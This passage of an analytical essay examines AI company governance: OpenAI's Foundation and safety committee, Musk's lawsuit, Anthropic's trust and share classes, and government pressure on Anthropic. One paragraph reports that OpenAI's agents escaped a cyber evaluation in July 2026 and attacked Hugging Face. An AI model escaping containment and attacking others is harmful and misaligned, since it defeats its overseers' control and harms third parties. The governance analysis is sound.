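| Mission | The company has the same mission as the Foundation, and on safety and security its directors may consider nothing else | OpenAI has not explained publicly which decisions count as safety and security |
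| Directors | Only the Foundation appoints them, and it can remove them | This lasts only while the Foundation holds its Class N shares, which it may give up |
| Safety and Security Committee | It can require precautions and halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release | Its members are part-time directors |
| Notice | The Foundation tells the attorney general at least 21 days before it consents to a change of control, a new mission or weaker Class N rights | The attorney general has no automatic veto |
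| Overlapping boards | Within a year, the committee's chair and at least one other Foundation director serve only on the Foundation's board | Everyone else may sit on both boards |

The safety committee's power may be the most useful of these because it is much smaller than the power to dismiss a chief executive. A delay of a few weeks gives employees little reason to revolt or investors to panic. The committee belongs to the Foundation, whose contract with the company gives the committee "an effective approval right" over safety and security decisions. Its chair can attend all of the company's board meetings.

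The Foundation can dismiss the company's directors, but Not For Private Gain, a campaign by critics of the restructuring, pointed out in November 2025 that this right is not exclusive. Others, presumably shareholders, may therefore be able to remove a director they dislike, although the Foundation would choose the replacement.

The 21 days are useful because they begin only when the attorney general has all the material facts, and he can hire experts at the Foundation's expense. If he objects, he can ask a court in San Francisco to intervene before the change happens. The list of events does not include a decision by the Foundation to surrender its Class N shares, though this would presumably count as a change of control. OpenAI and the attorney general can end the memorandum at any time by written agreement, without anyone else's consent. A future attorney general who cared less about OpenAI's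 mission could therefore agree to give up the state's protections.

The conditions also require OpenAI to publish its Charter as a description of the principles it "will use to execute the Mission", though this is a weaker obligation than having to follow them. The Charter still contains the stop-and-assist clause that Altman's 2026 principles omit, so an attorney general can ask OpenAI how it would keep that promise, and has more standing to insist on an answer than the rival would.

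### The first year under the conditions

Not For Private Gain (September 2026) checked 20 of OpenAI's commitments. It was written by Tyler Whitmer, Vivian Dong and Ben Rashkovich of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and Nathan Calvin and Brian McGrail of Encode AI. It rated OpenAI compliant on five commitments and "presumed compliant" on eight, where there was no sign of a breach but often no direct evidence of compliance either. It judged that OpenAI might be breaking three. The other four were partly met, uncertain or not yet due. So well-informed critics using public information could confirm compliance with only a quarter of the commitments.

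The safety committee's record is the most encouraging part. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified at the Musk trial that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, that its requests for more data had caused other delays, and that nobody had resisted. He did not say which models were delayed or what had worried the committee, so it's hard to tell whether the committee has yet blocked something the company badly wanted.

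The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 was a harder test. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". The company resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, a few days before the agents attacked Hugging Face. The committee's power to halt a release would not have helped, because the agents escaped from a test of an unreleased model. The committee could have demanded other precautions, but only if someone had told it about the problem, and OpenAI has not disclosed whether anyone did. OpenAI says the committee is overseeing its investigation of the attack.

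Not For Private Gain also found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff to help the committee, and the Foundation had no chief executive. When asked about research staff, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company "does AI research and ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". That description omits the Foundation's power to stop the company's releases, though given the question, he may not have meant to describe its powers.

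On 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, as its second director with no seat on the company's board. California's wording is "at least one current NFP director" (NFP meaning the nonprofit) besides Kolter, which could mean that an existing Foundation director had to leave the company's board. Even OpenAI's critics accept that Christiano's appointment met the requirement. But the Foundation's other nine directors serve on both boards, and they can outvote Christiano and Kolter on anything, including whether to give up the Class N shares.

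In the OpenAI Report Card, published a year after the agreement, critics judged that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". The critics were probably the coalition EyesOnOpenAI. They mention a letter they sent Bonta in May 2026, and the Economic Security Project describes a letter in which EyesOnOpenAI asked him to reopen the deal because of evidence from the Musk trial. The critics also object to OpenAI's $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo own shares. Russell reported in The Sacramento Bee that EyesOnOpenAI had asked Bonta to investigate the same contract (*OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties*).

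The card's complaint about conflicts of interest is stronger than its claim, based on the tax return, that OpenAI removed safety from its mission. The memorandum requires most of the company's directors to be independent, but it lets the board itself decide who qualifies.

OpenAI's account of the year is more favourable but scattered. It includes Kolter's testimony and the company's decision in August to slow some training, adopt new safeguards and update its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI also asked California's governor to strengthen the state's AI safety law with independent audits and shutdown controls. The conditions require the company to report publicly on progress towards its mission at least once a year, and by September it had not published the first report. That report would be the natural place for OpenAI to answer its critics by disclosing the safety committee's contract and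 staff, and the dates on which the committee intervened.

Bonta's office has announced an investigation of the Hugging Face attack, according to the report card. In *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Aguilar and Bracy, 2026), members of EyesOnOpenAI also called on the federal securities regulator to get involved ahead of OpenAI's expected stock-market listing. The regulator's main job is to protect investors, so it can demand that OpenAI describe the Foundation's powers accurately, but it has little reason to strengthen them.

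### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk tried to object as a donor. He had given OpenAI about $38 million in its early years, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). In 2024 he sued, claiming that his gifts had created a charitable trust, which would have required OpenAI to use the money only for the purpose he gave it for. Such a trust would have put him in a much better position than an ordinary donor.

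In March 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused Elon Musk's request to block OpenAI's restructuring because whether a trust existed "remains a toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. That spring she also dismissed his claim that OpenAI had broken an express contract, but let him argue that the parties' conduct had implied one, as Law360's *Some OpenAI Defenses Nixed In 'Over-Litigated' Musk Suit* reported. So Musk had given tens of millions of dollars without a document that clearly stated the promise he later wanted to enforce.

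In January 2026 the judge sent Musk's claims of fraud, unjust enrichment and breach of charitable trust to trial, along with a claim that Microsoft had helped OpenAI breach its duties, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Opinion Allowing Elon Musk's Claims Against OpenAI to Go Forward* (2026). The evidence included a private note in which Brockman worried about professing commitment to the nonprofit. "[I]f three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie," he wrote, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. Fortune (2026) reported that Musk's allegations had narrowed to unjust enrichment and breach of charitable trust by the time the trial opened that spring. He wanted more than $130 billion, Altman's removal and a reversal of the restructuring.

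On 18 May a jury of nine took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but the judge accepted its verdict and dismissed the claims. Musk had three years to sue over a breach of charitable trust and two years over unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits*. The jury found that any harm to him occurred before the cut-off dates, which were August 2021 and August 2022 for the claims against OpenAI and November 2021 for the claim against Microsoft. Musk said he didn't understand the full extent of OpenAI's transformation until 2023.

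The jurors never had to decide whether OpenAI had broken a promise. Under the verdict form, they were to skip that question if the claims were filed too late, as Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* explains. So the verdict neither clears OpenAI nor settles how far a charity can go in turning itself into a business.

Musk promised to appeal, but other claims in the case are still open, so he first needs the judge to issue a separate final judgment on the ones he lost. He asked for one on 19 May. According to an October account from Mondaq, she had not granted it and he had not filed a notice of appeal, although The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) treated his promise as an appeal. The open claims are mainly about competition, along with OpenAI's counterclaims. The judge appointed a mediator in July to try to settle them, according to NDTV Profit's *Musk-Altman Judge Sends OpenAI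 Battle To Mediator*. An appeal by Musk's company xAI has reached the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, but it concerns alleged theft of trade secrets. A separate competition case that Musk's companies brought in Texas is due for trial on 15 March 2027.

Time limits make a founding promise hard to enforce, because missions tend to change gradually. If Musk had sued over the capped-profit subsidiary in 2019, OpenAI could have answered that the nonprofit still controlled everything. By the time the change looked serious to him, the jury thought he was too late. California's attorney general has ten years to bring a similar claim, which is another reason the state is the better enforcer. Musk was also an imperfect defender of the mission because he owned a competitor and, according to OpenAI's lawyers, had once proposed a for-profit structure under his own control.

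A future donor could avoid much of this with a written gift agreement listing the events that would break the promise, such as removing the profit cap, and giving the donor an explicit right to sue. The agreement could also require the company to certify every year that none of these events had occurred. A false certificate would be a new breach with a clear date, so the donor wouldn't have to prove when a slow change of direction had become obvious. Employees could ask for a similar promise in their contracts, though few have enough bargaining power to get one.

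### xAI's quieter change

Musk founded xAI in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, that state's version of a public benefit corporation. CNBC reported in August 2025, citing state records, that xAI had given up this status by May 2024. It apparently did not announce the change. If the report is right, xAI dropped its formal commitment to a public purpose in the same year that Musk sued OpenAI for abandoning its own. xAI has since become part of SpaceX, and Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) reports that the Texas case now lists it as SpaceX Super Intelligence.

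Outsiders had no way to object to xAI's change of status. xAI had no charity above it, so no attorney general was supervising a charitable purpose or entitled to 21 days' notice. In general, only shareholders and directors can enforce a benefit corporation's purpose. In Delaware, shareholders must together own at least 2% of the company to sue over how directors balance that purpose against profit. OpenAI was valued at $852 billion by the time of the Musk trial, so 2% would be about $17 billion of shares. Once a company is listed on a stock exchange, $2 million of shares is enough, so a listing would let many more people sue OpenAI over its purpose. xAI was privately held, and the shareholders who could have objected were the ones whose votes it needed to make the change.

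## Can an independent trust keep a public company to its purpose?

xAI could give up its public purpose quietly because only its own shareholders and directors had a say. Anthropic's founders wanted part of that say to belong to people who would gain nothing from a higher share price. They created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees without a financial stake in Anthropic that elects part of its board. For its first three years the trust dealt with a private company. Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq stock exchange on 19 November 2026, and the trust now works alongside public investors and a new voting block that belongs to the founders.

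### A stockholder with nothing to gain

In 2023 Anthropic said it did not think public benefit status was enough. That status lets directors weigh the public interest, but only stockholders can elect, remove or sue them. A director could lose the seat for voting to delay a dangerous model, even if the vote was legal. Anthropic's solution was to add "a different kind of stockholder", which would help choose the directors but have no interest in profits.

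This stockholder is a purpose trust. In an ordinary trust, the trustees manage property for particular beneficiaries, who can sue if the trustees misuse it. The trustees of a purpose trust serve a stated aim instead, which suits a company meant to benefit everyone. Anthropic's trust shares the company's aim, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. But the trustees may not ignore investors. They must see that the company combines its mission with the pursuit of profit, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, three lawyers who helped Anthropic design the trust.

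The trust has never owned Anthropic's business, so Anthropic could sell shares to investors without first buying out a charity. But the Delaware statute that permits such trusts is for noncharitable purposes, so no attorney general supervises this one the way the attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise OpenAI's nonprofit.

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. They included Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health charity and still chairs the trust, and Paul Christiano, who has since become a director of OpenAI's Foundation. Trustees serve one-year terms, and the sitting trustees elect their successors. They must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive about appointments, but they make the decision themselves. The short terms let trustees drop a colleague who has lost interest, though they could also use them to drop one who keeps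 raising awkward questions.

Anthropic calls the trustees "financially disinterested", which means they cannot own shares, but the company may still pay them for their time. Neither Anthropic's account of the trust nor its lawyers' account mentions a fee. According to an anonymous web page called *the trust*, the trustees draw no salary, but this is weak evidence. A modest fee would probably do little harm, because Anthropic could not threaten to end it by refusing to reappoint a trustee.

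### From one seat to a majority

Anthropic planned to increase the trust's power gradually. The trust would first elect one of five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised more money, and would in any event elect a majority within four years. Anthropic wanted time to correct mistakes in an experimental design, and thought young companies work best when few people are involved in decisions.

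The trust was slow to use its rights. It was due to elect its first director in September 2023, but Anthropic did not announce Jay Kreps, from the software company Confluent, until May 2024. The trust gained the right to a second seat in July 2024 and a third that November. Advanced Television's *Netflix's Hastings appointed to Anthropic board* (2025) reported that the trust appointed Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings in May 2025. According to the anonymous page, the trust gained its majority on 14 April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, joined the board. If that date is right, the trust could have had a majority about 17 months earlier.

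The trustees may have had trouble finding good candidates, and nobody has shown that the company obstructed them. But Anthropic spent those months with fewer independent directors than its own rules allowed, while its models were improving quickly.

### Five classes of shares

Anthropic's common stock has five classes, according to the prospectus for its stock-market listing. The table is based on NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* and a close reading by the blogger thezvi, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (an S-1 is the document a company files before it lists).

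| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, and the founders as individuals | General matters, one vote per share | Yes |
| N | Business partners such as Google and Amazon, and Anthropic's public benefit fund | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders, mostly in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity | A few special matters | No |
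| F | Founder LLC, a company that belongs to seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the total vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | The election and removal of "Class T directors" | No |

Class F is a single share whose voting weight adjusts to the number of other votes. If the Class A shares carry 1 billion votes, the founders' Class F share carries about 1.004 billion. If Anthropic then issues 200 million more Class A shares, the founders' share carries about 1.205 billion. The founders can therefore sell stock or raise new money for years without losing control of general votes. Each founder also holds roughly 240 million Class A shares, including some options and shares not yet earned, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

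Each of Founder LLC's seven members has one vote, and a majority normally decides how the LLC casts its 50.1%, although some decisions need more, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, an account of the final prospectus. If the founders cannot produce a majority, the LLC's votes are generally split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. For example, if 60% of the Class A votes favoured a proposal, 60% of the founders' votes would too, so the public investors would in effect decide.

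This founder control was a late addition. Anthropic's lawyers filed seven drafts of the prospectus, and The National Law Review's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* found no founder share in the first. A later draft added it, without an expiry date. In the first draft the trust had no comparable rival. The company added one while it was preparing to sell shares to the public, though public investors have often accepted founders with extra votes.

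Class F can still end. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, a further 450-day period begins, after which Anthropic takes the share back without paying for it. Five of the seven founders would have to leave first, and the founders' control would then last about another year and a half. Power could become very concentrated before then, because with three founders left, two of them could direct half of the company's general votes.

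Once the Class F share is gone, the Class A shareholders elect the directors whom the founders used to choose, and the trust keeps its own seats. KSL reported from the filing that the board also becomes staggered then. This part of Anthropic's takeover defence is therefore not yet in effect. That seems sensible, because a hostile buyer cannot win a general vote while the founders hold 50.1%, and a staggered board is needed to slow one down only after the founders lose that majority.

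Anthropic has also planned for losing the Class T share, with the stated aim to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Even if the share went to someone with no commitment to the mission, the directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. Those provisions protect the mission much less than the trust does. Anthropic created the trust because a legal duty to consider the public does little when nobody with power over the directors wants them to take it seriously, and Anthropic would be back in that position without the Class T share.

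### Seven seats and a four-to-three vote

Reports differ on whether the trust elects three or four of Anthropic's seven directors. Some count four because the prospectus describes the Class T directors as a majority of the board. The Associated Press, in a more detailed report carried by Boston 25 News, counts three and treats the seventh seat separately, which explains the difference.

| Seats | Who chooses the director | Who can remove the director |
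|---|---|---|
| Three | The trust alone | The trust alone |
| Three | The other stockholders, with 50.1% of the vote in the founders' hands | The same stockholders |
| One | The trust nominates, and the board's nominating committee must consent | Nobody, unless the committee consents |

The trust can freely choose only three of the four Class T directors. Under the 2024 certificate of incorporation, it could fill three of five board seats by itself, which was a majority. To choose a majority now, it needs the agreement of a committee that the Associated Press expects the founders to control.

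Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister, sits on that committee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts a "controlled company", and Anthropic qualifies because the trust elects most of the board. The trust's formal majority therefore allows a founder to sit on the committee that limits the trust.

Suppose Anthropic has finished a new model. The trust's three directors want another three months of testing, but the three directors elected by stockholders want to release it now.

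| The seventh director | Result | What the losing side can do about the seventh director |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the trust's directors | Delay, by four votes to three | The founders cannot replace the director without a new nominee from the trust |
| Agrees with the founders' directors | Release, by four votes to three | The trust cannot remove the director without the committee's consent |
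| Has resigned, and the two sides cannot agree on a successor | A tie of three to three | Each side can go on refusing the other's candidate |

The trust and the founders each need the seventh director's vote to win. A tied motion normally fails, so a tie favours the side that prefers what happens when the board does nothing. If managers can release a model without board approval, the trust's directors need a fourth vote to stop them, but if every major release needs approval, the founders need a fourth vote to proceed. The first arrangement is usual for product decisions, and it favours the founders because they run the company. Requiring board approval for every frontier release could therefore help the trust as much as another seat would.

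By the same arithmetic, the arrangement protects Anthropic much better from a buyer the founders oppose than from one they favor. The founders can defeat a merger in the stockholders' vote without the trust's help. If they want to sell, the trust's three directors can block the sale only if the seventh director joins them. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, that director could probably weigh the mission against the price, which the Revlon rule would not allow at an ordinary company.

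Real directors might not divide so neatly. The trust's appointees owe duties to the company and can vote against the trustees' wishes, and a director elected with the founders' votes may also want more testing. But the trustees can replace any of their three appointees who disappoint them, and the founders can replace theirs, so the example is probably realistic when both sides care deeply about the question.

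### How stockholders can overrule the trust

Anthropic intended the trust's original form to be open to change. Morley and colleagues described three ways to change it. The trustees could agree to an amendment with the stockholders, or with the directors until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board. A supermajority of stockholders could also act without the trustees' consent, which Anthropic called a "failsafe". The required supermajority would rise over time, because the company would have more experience with the trust and the technology would be more dangerous.

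Anthropic gave no percentages in 2023. In 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes the blog AI Lab Watch, obtained the certificate of incorporation from the state of Delaware. His post *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* describes two routes, either of which was enough on the stockholders' side.

| Route | Before November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate votes by three groups | A majority of the founders' voting common stock, of the first investors' preferred stock, and of the other voting preferred stock | 75% of the founders' stock, 50% of the first investors' and 75% of the rest |
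| One combined vote | 75% of all votes | 85% of all votes |

At least 75% of the directors also had to approve. On a board of five that meant four directors, so once the trust had elected three, stockholders needed at least two of the trust's directors to agree. Stein-Perlman thought this would protect the trust well from changes to the certificate. He was less sure about the trust agreement, a separate contract that Anthropic had not published.

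These thresholds are public, but they can't be relied on as the current rule, because preferred stock usually converts to common stock when a company lists, which would leave nobody to cast the separate votes. A company that lists must file its certificate with the securities regulator, so the current figures should also be public. Libnanews notes only that the Class T share has its own conditions for amendment. According to thezvi, the founders can overrule the trust if the employees support them.

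That makes Class E important. In November 2023 OpenAI's staff overturned their board's decision by threatening to leave. If thezvi is right, Anthropic's staff have a formal vote for a similar purpose, though only on the founders' side. Employees get most of those votes by pledging shares to charity, so the voters with the most influence may be those who care least about getting richer. But people who plan to give money away can also want more to give, and most of them will be loyal to the founders who hired them.

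There is a case for a failsafe, since trustees can be wrong or drift from the company's purpose, and investors might have refused to fund a company that five outsiders could damage without any remedy. A paper that Fortune (2026) described in June judged Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's and identified the investors' supermajority as the key difference. But the value of a failsafe depends on who can use it. A widely spread group of investors would struggle to reach 85% unless the trustees had done something plainly foolish. Seven founders and a loyal staff, whose decisions the trust exists to check, could organise much faster.

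The trust's share of board seats, for example, fell from three in five to three in seven. Under the 2023 rules, a change that weakened the trust needed either the trustees' agreement or a supermajority to override them. If the trustees agreed, they may have received something in return, such as better access to information. Anthropic could usefully explain what, if anything, they received.

### Is the trust powerless?

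Before he obtained the certificate, Stein-Perlman argued in a post that the trust might be powerless, because Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. He was slightly reassured to find nothing very bad in the certificate, but his concerns remained in some form. The prospectus answers some of them.

He said it was crucial to know who controlled the various kinds of stock. Some commenters imagined an activist investor who would buy enough stock to abolish the trust, install managers who cared only about profit, and sell at a higher price. Others pointed to the large stakes of Google and Amazon. The new structure largely addresses both concerns. Google's and Amazon's Class N shares have no ordinary votes, and an activist who bought every Class A share would have only 49.9% of the vote. But this protection depends on the founders, and the activist's plan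 becomes more realistic after they leave. Even then, the trust would keep its seats unless the activist could also meet the conditions for changing Class T.

Stein-Perlman expected most of the company's and stockholders' power over the trust to come from the unpublished trust agreement. He was particularly troubled by a clause that lets the company, and groups of long-standing stockholders with enough shares, enforce the trust, because he thought they might use it to subvert the trustees. A more innocent explanation is that a purpose trust has no beneficiaries to sue, so somebody else must be able to go to court if trustees take bribes or ignore their duties. But the choice of enforcers is lopsided, because investors will notice trustees who sacrifice profit and have a reason to sue them, while the public, who are harmed if trustees neglect safety, have no right to sue. Anthropic could improve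 this by also naming an outside enforcer, such as a university or a safety organisation.

The 2024 certificate required Anthropic to give the trust five calendar days to intervene before selling or transferring stock with half or more of the votes. That is hardly enough time for part-time trustees to read a merger agreement, let alone replace directors. The attorneys general who supervise OpenAI's nonprofit get at least 21 days. Stein-Perlman would have preferred the trust's notice to apply to transfers as small as about 2%, though he said he did not know how much this would burden the company.

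The trustees' right to information is better, though it helps only if they know what to ask about. They can request whatever they reasonably need, and the company may refuse in limited cases, such as to protect customers' secrets or avoid a clearly excessive expense.

thezvi's strongest criticism is that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The directors who joined through it come from software, entertainment and medicine, and the three trustees the anonymous page lists in 2026 come from global health, national security policy and the law. People with these backgrounds can recognise a chief executive who misleads them, but they would find it harder to tell whether a safety test was adequate, and would often have to rely on Anthropic's own researchers. Christiano could have helped them judge the tests, but he no longer appears on the list.

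The trust is stronger in one respect than its critics feared in 2024, because outside investors will find it very hard to remove. It has less power against the founders, since it lost the unconditional majority that its original design promised. The trustees and founders have not yet publicly disagreed about anything important, so there is little evidence of how either side would behave in a dispute.

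### Do the founders and trustees answer to anyone?

Other critics think the trustees and founders have too much power. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four of the seven founders can direct the 50.1% vote, and that public investors cannot change the result of a general vote "regardless of how they vote". The trustees choose their own successors and own no shares, so they lose no money if the company's value falls. Anthropic warned investors about much of this. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reported a caution in the prospectus that the interests of the trust and the founders may differ from those of other stockholders.

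Anthropic replies in the filing that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. Investors have to take this claim about character largely on faith. The better argument for the structure is that it divides power. No founder can control the vote alone, as Elon Musk can at SpaceX. If the founders deadlock, the decision goes to the public investors. The trust can block the founders on the board if the seventh director agrees with it, and the trustees face a vote of their peers every year. Their lawyers also presented the duty to consult the company and the possibility of a lawsuit as ways to keep the trustees accountable.

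Most of these checks are internal, though, and the seven founders check one another less than seven independent people would. They agree about almost everything, work together every day, have stayed united since they left OpenAI, and all became rich from the same shares. Their promise to give away 80% of their wealth weakens the financial motive, but they still have ambition and naturally believe that Anthropic should win.

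Listing adds some outside pressure. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that public companies release more information because many more people are asking questions. Listing also lets far more shareholders sue over how the directors balance the public purpose against profit. But Anthropic has wide discretion over how to measure whether it is benefiting humanity, according to experts in the same AP report, so a plaintiff would struggle to prove that the directors got the balance wrong. A few measurable commitments, for instance on how long outside evaluators get to test each model, would help investors and the public far more than a general statement of purpose.

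### What the trustees could do in an emergency

The trust can elect and remove directors of Anthropic, who supervise the company's strategy and managers, and it can give advice. It cannot dismiss the chief executive or order the company to pause training or withdraw a model. Anthropic chose these limits deliberately, and said in 2023 that it did not expect the trust to intervene in ordinary commercial decisions. It wanted the trust to give the company's leaders a reason to take extreme risks seriously, for example by evaluating future models carefully rather than rushing them to market.

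If the trustees concluded that Dario Amodei had abandoned the mission, they would first have to persuade their own three directors, or replace them. Those three would then need the seventh director's vote to dismiss him. If the seventh refused, the trustees would have to ask a committee that includes Amodei's sister to agree to a replacement. Gadinis said more generally that the trustees would have to go through the effort of removing directors and "may not be able to remove a majority".

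Even if the vote succeeded, the other founders would still have half of the general vote, three board seats and, very likely, the sympathy of the staff. They could immediately start seeking the votes to overrule the trust. The directors who dismissed Altman, by contrast, had no stockholders who could vote them out.

The trust is better suited to slow problems than to sudden ones. It can choose directors who ask about safety at every meeting, which over several years could change how managers behave. As a contingency plan for value drift it is incomplete, because it establishes who decides but not what should prompt them to act or what they should do. The trustees could fill part of that gap by writing down which events would lead them to replace a director and giving the list to the board.

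A smaller power, over model releases, might also be more useful to the trust than the one it has. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, made up of Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. If the certificate required the committee's consent before each frontier release, and the trust chose the committee's members, the trust's appointees could delay a model without winning over the seventh director or removing anybody. OpenAI's safety committee already has a similar power.

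## What can a company do if a government tries to take control of it?

Anthropic's trust and founder shares can keep out a hostile buyer, but a government does not need shares to control a company. In 2026 the US government excluded Anthropic from military work and later issued an order that took its two newest models offline for 18 days. If a government is hostile, Shovelain's checklist suggests that the company shut down or move to another country. Both are harder than they sound, and people will often disagree about whether a government is hostile.

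### Four kinds of control

Regulation sets rules for every company in the same position, such as a duty to report dangerous test results. A government applies contract pressure when it threatens to stop buying from a company, or to stop its own suppliers from buying from it, unless the company changes its terms. Officials compel service when they order the company to supply something it would rather withhold. In a seizure, the government takes the company's property, such as its computers or model weights, and decides how to use it.

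A company can usually decline a government contract legally, but refusing a valid compulsory order can be a crime. If the company's plan called both a "takeover", the company would probably respond too drastically to the contract or too weakly to the order.

There is also a good case that an elected government should be able to overrule a company, since voters can replace a president but did not choose the chief executive of an AI laboratory. An army also needs to know before a battle what its equipment will do. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, made this case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He objected to a critical supplier keeping control over lawful military uses of its technology, though he accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business.

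This argument is strongest when the legislature has authorised what the government wants and a court can review it. It is weaker when few laws cover the use, because "all lawful uses" then means whatever the government's lawyers will approve. Congress, for example, wrote most surveillance law before any machine could read and summarise everyone's messages. An elected government could also use powerful AI to avoid losing the next election, in which case a company that refused to help would be protecting voters.

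Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe models through a process set by statute. So a contingency plan would do better to base its triggers on what officials do than on whether they seem hostile. For example, the plan could take effect if officials disobey a court ruling in the company's favour. That trigger would work under any president, and employees with different politics could all accept it.

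### What American law allows

The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, lets the president require companies to accept orders for national defence and fill them before other work. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use it to change Anthropic's terms of service. The Commerce Department's rules for these orders let a supplier refuse a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale, or an order for something it does not supply. Anthropic could have argued that its usage limits were regular terms, and that a Claude retrained to ignore them was a product it had never made. The government could have replied that it was ordering the same model and that limits on use are not terms of sale. No court has decided the question. Wilfully disobeying a valid order carries up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine, which is trivial for a company but might worry its executives.

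The government can exclude a supplier from sensitive systems by designating it a supply-chain risk. This takes business away from the company but cannot force it to supply anything. The Pentagon has made such designations under two statutes. Section 3252 of the military code covers the risk that an adversary will sabotage a system, while the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers manipulation by "any person".

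Export controls let the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends sensitive goods, software or technology abroad. The department can impose this requirement on a single company through a private notice called an "is informed" letter.

The president can also declare an emergency over a foreign threat and restrict dealings in property in which foreigners have an interest. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that these emergency powers are an even weaker legal basis than export controls for cutting foreigners off from an AI model. One reason is that Congress exempted "informational materials" from these powers, and those arguably include a model and its answers.

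None of these powers clearly lets a president seize an AI company. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The companies sued within hours. Eight weeks later, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled six to three against Truman. It held that a president needs authority from Congress or the Constitution to take private property, and Congress had earlier declined to allow seizures as a way of settling labour disputes.

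The *Youngstown* ruling limits what a president can do without Congress, so it would not stop Congress from authorising the seizure of an AI company. Congress has already passed narrower seizure laws. For example, a 1948 law lets the president take over a plant that refuses a compulsory order for certain military goods.

The Constitution also requires the government to pay just compensation, normally the market value of what it takes. Ahead of Anthropic's stock-market listing, Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business* reported that the company could be valued at $2 trillion. That is roughly twice what the Pentagon spends in a year, so buying the whole company would almost certainly need a vote in Congress. Taking a copy of the weights might cost far less, because the company would keep the original. In either case, the government would pay the owners for their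 financial loss, but it would pay nobody for the loss of control over how the model is used.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to its internal AI platform, GenAI.mil. According to SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Pentagon can’t ban Anthropic’s AI models* (2026), Anthropic's terms barred customers from using Claude to conduct mass surveillance of Americans or build autonomous weapons. The Pentagon asked for a clause permitting "all lawful uses" instead.

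Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. But it refused to give up its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

On 27 February 2026 Trump and his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced on social media that they would remove Anthropic from the government's supply chain. Anthropic replied that "no amount of intimidation or punishment" would change its position and that it would go to court.

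On 3 March, Hegseth signed a determination under the 2018 act that Claude posed a "significant supply chain risk" and that no milder measure was reasonably available. The Pentagon set a 180-day deadline for removing Anthropic's products from its systems and barred contractors from using them on Pentagon work. It also designated the company under Section 3252. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (the administration's name for the Defense Department), told customers that the designation covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts.

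Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts, with opposite results.

| Date in 2026 | Federal district court in California (Section 3252) | D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court (2018 act) |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocks the government's measures | |
| 8 April | | Three judges refuse to suspend the designation |
| 27 August | Lin rules for Anthropic and sets the designation aside | |
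| 25 September | | The judges uphold the designation, by two votes to one |
| 13 October | | Anthropic asks the full court to rehear the case |

The California victory was limited from the start, because Lin (2026) wrote in her March order that the Pentagon did not have to use Claude and could lawfully switch to other suppliers. The judges in Washington sided with the government. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", as quoted by MeriTalk, against the prospect of courts managing how the military obtains AI during an active conflict.

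In August, Lin found that a supplier that openly enforces its contract is not an adversary committing sabotage. She also found that officials had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had not given it a fair chance to respond first. The officials had weakened their own case by threatening to use the Defense Production Act, which would have treated Claude as essential to national security, and by continuing to negotiate with Anthropic after calling it a danger.

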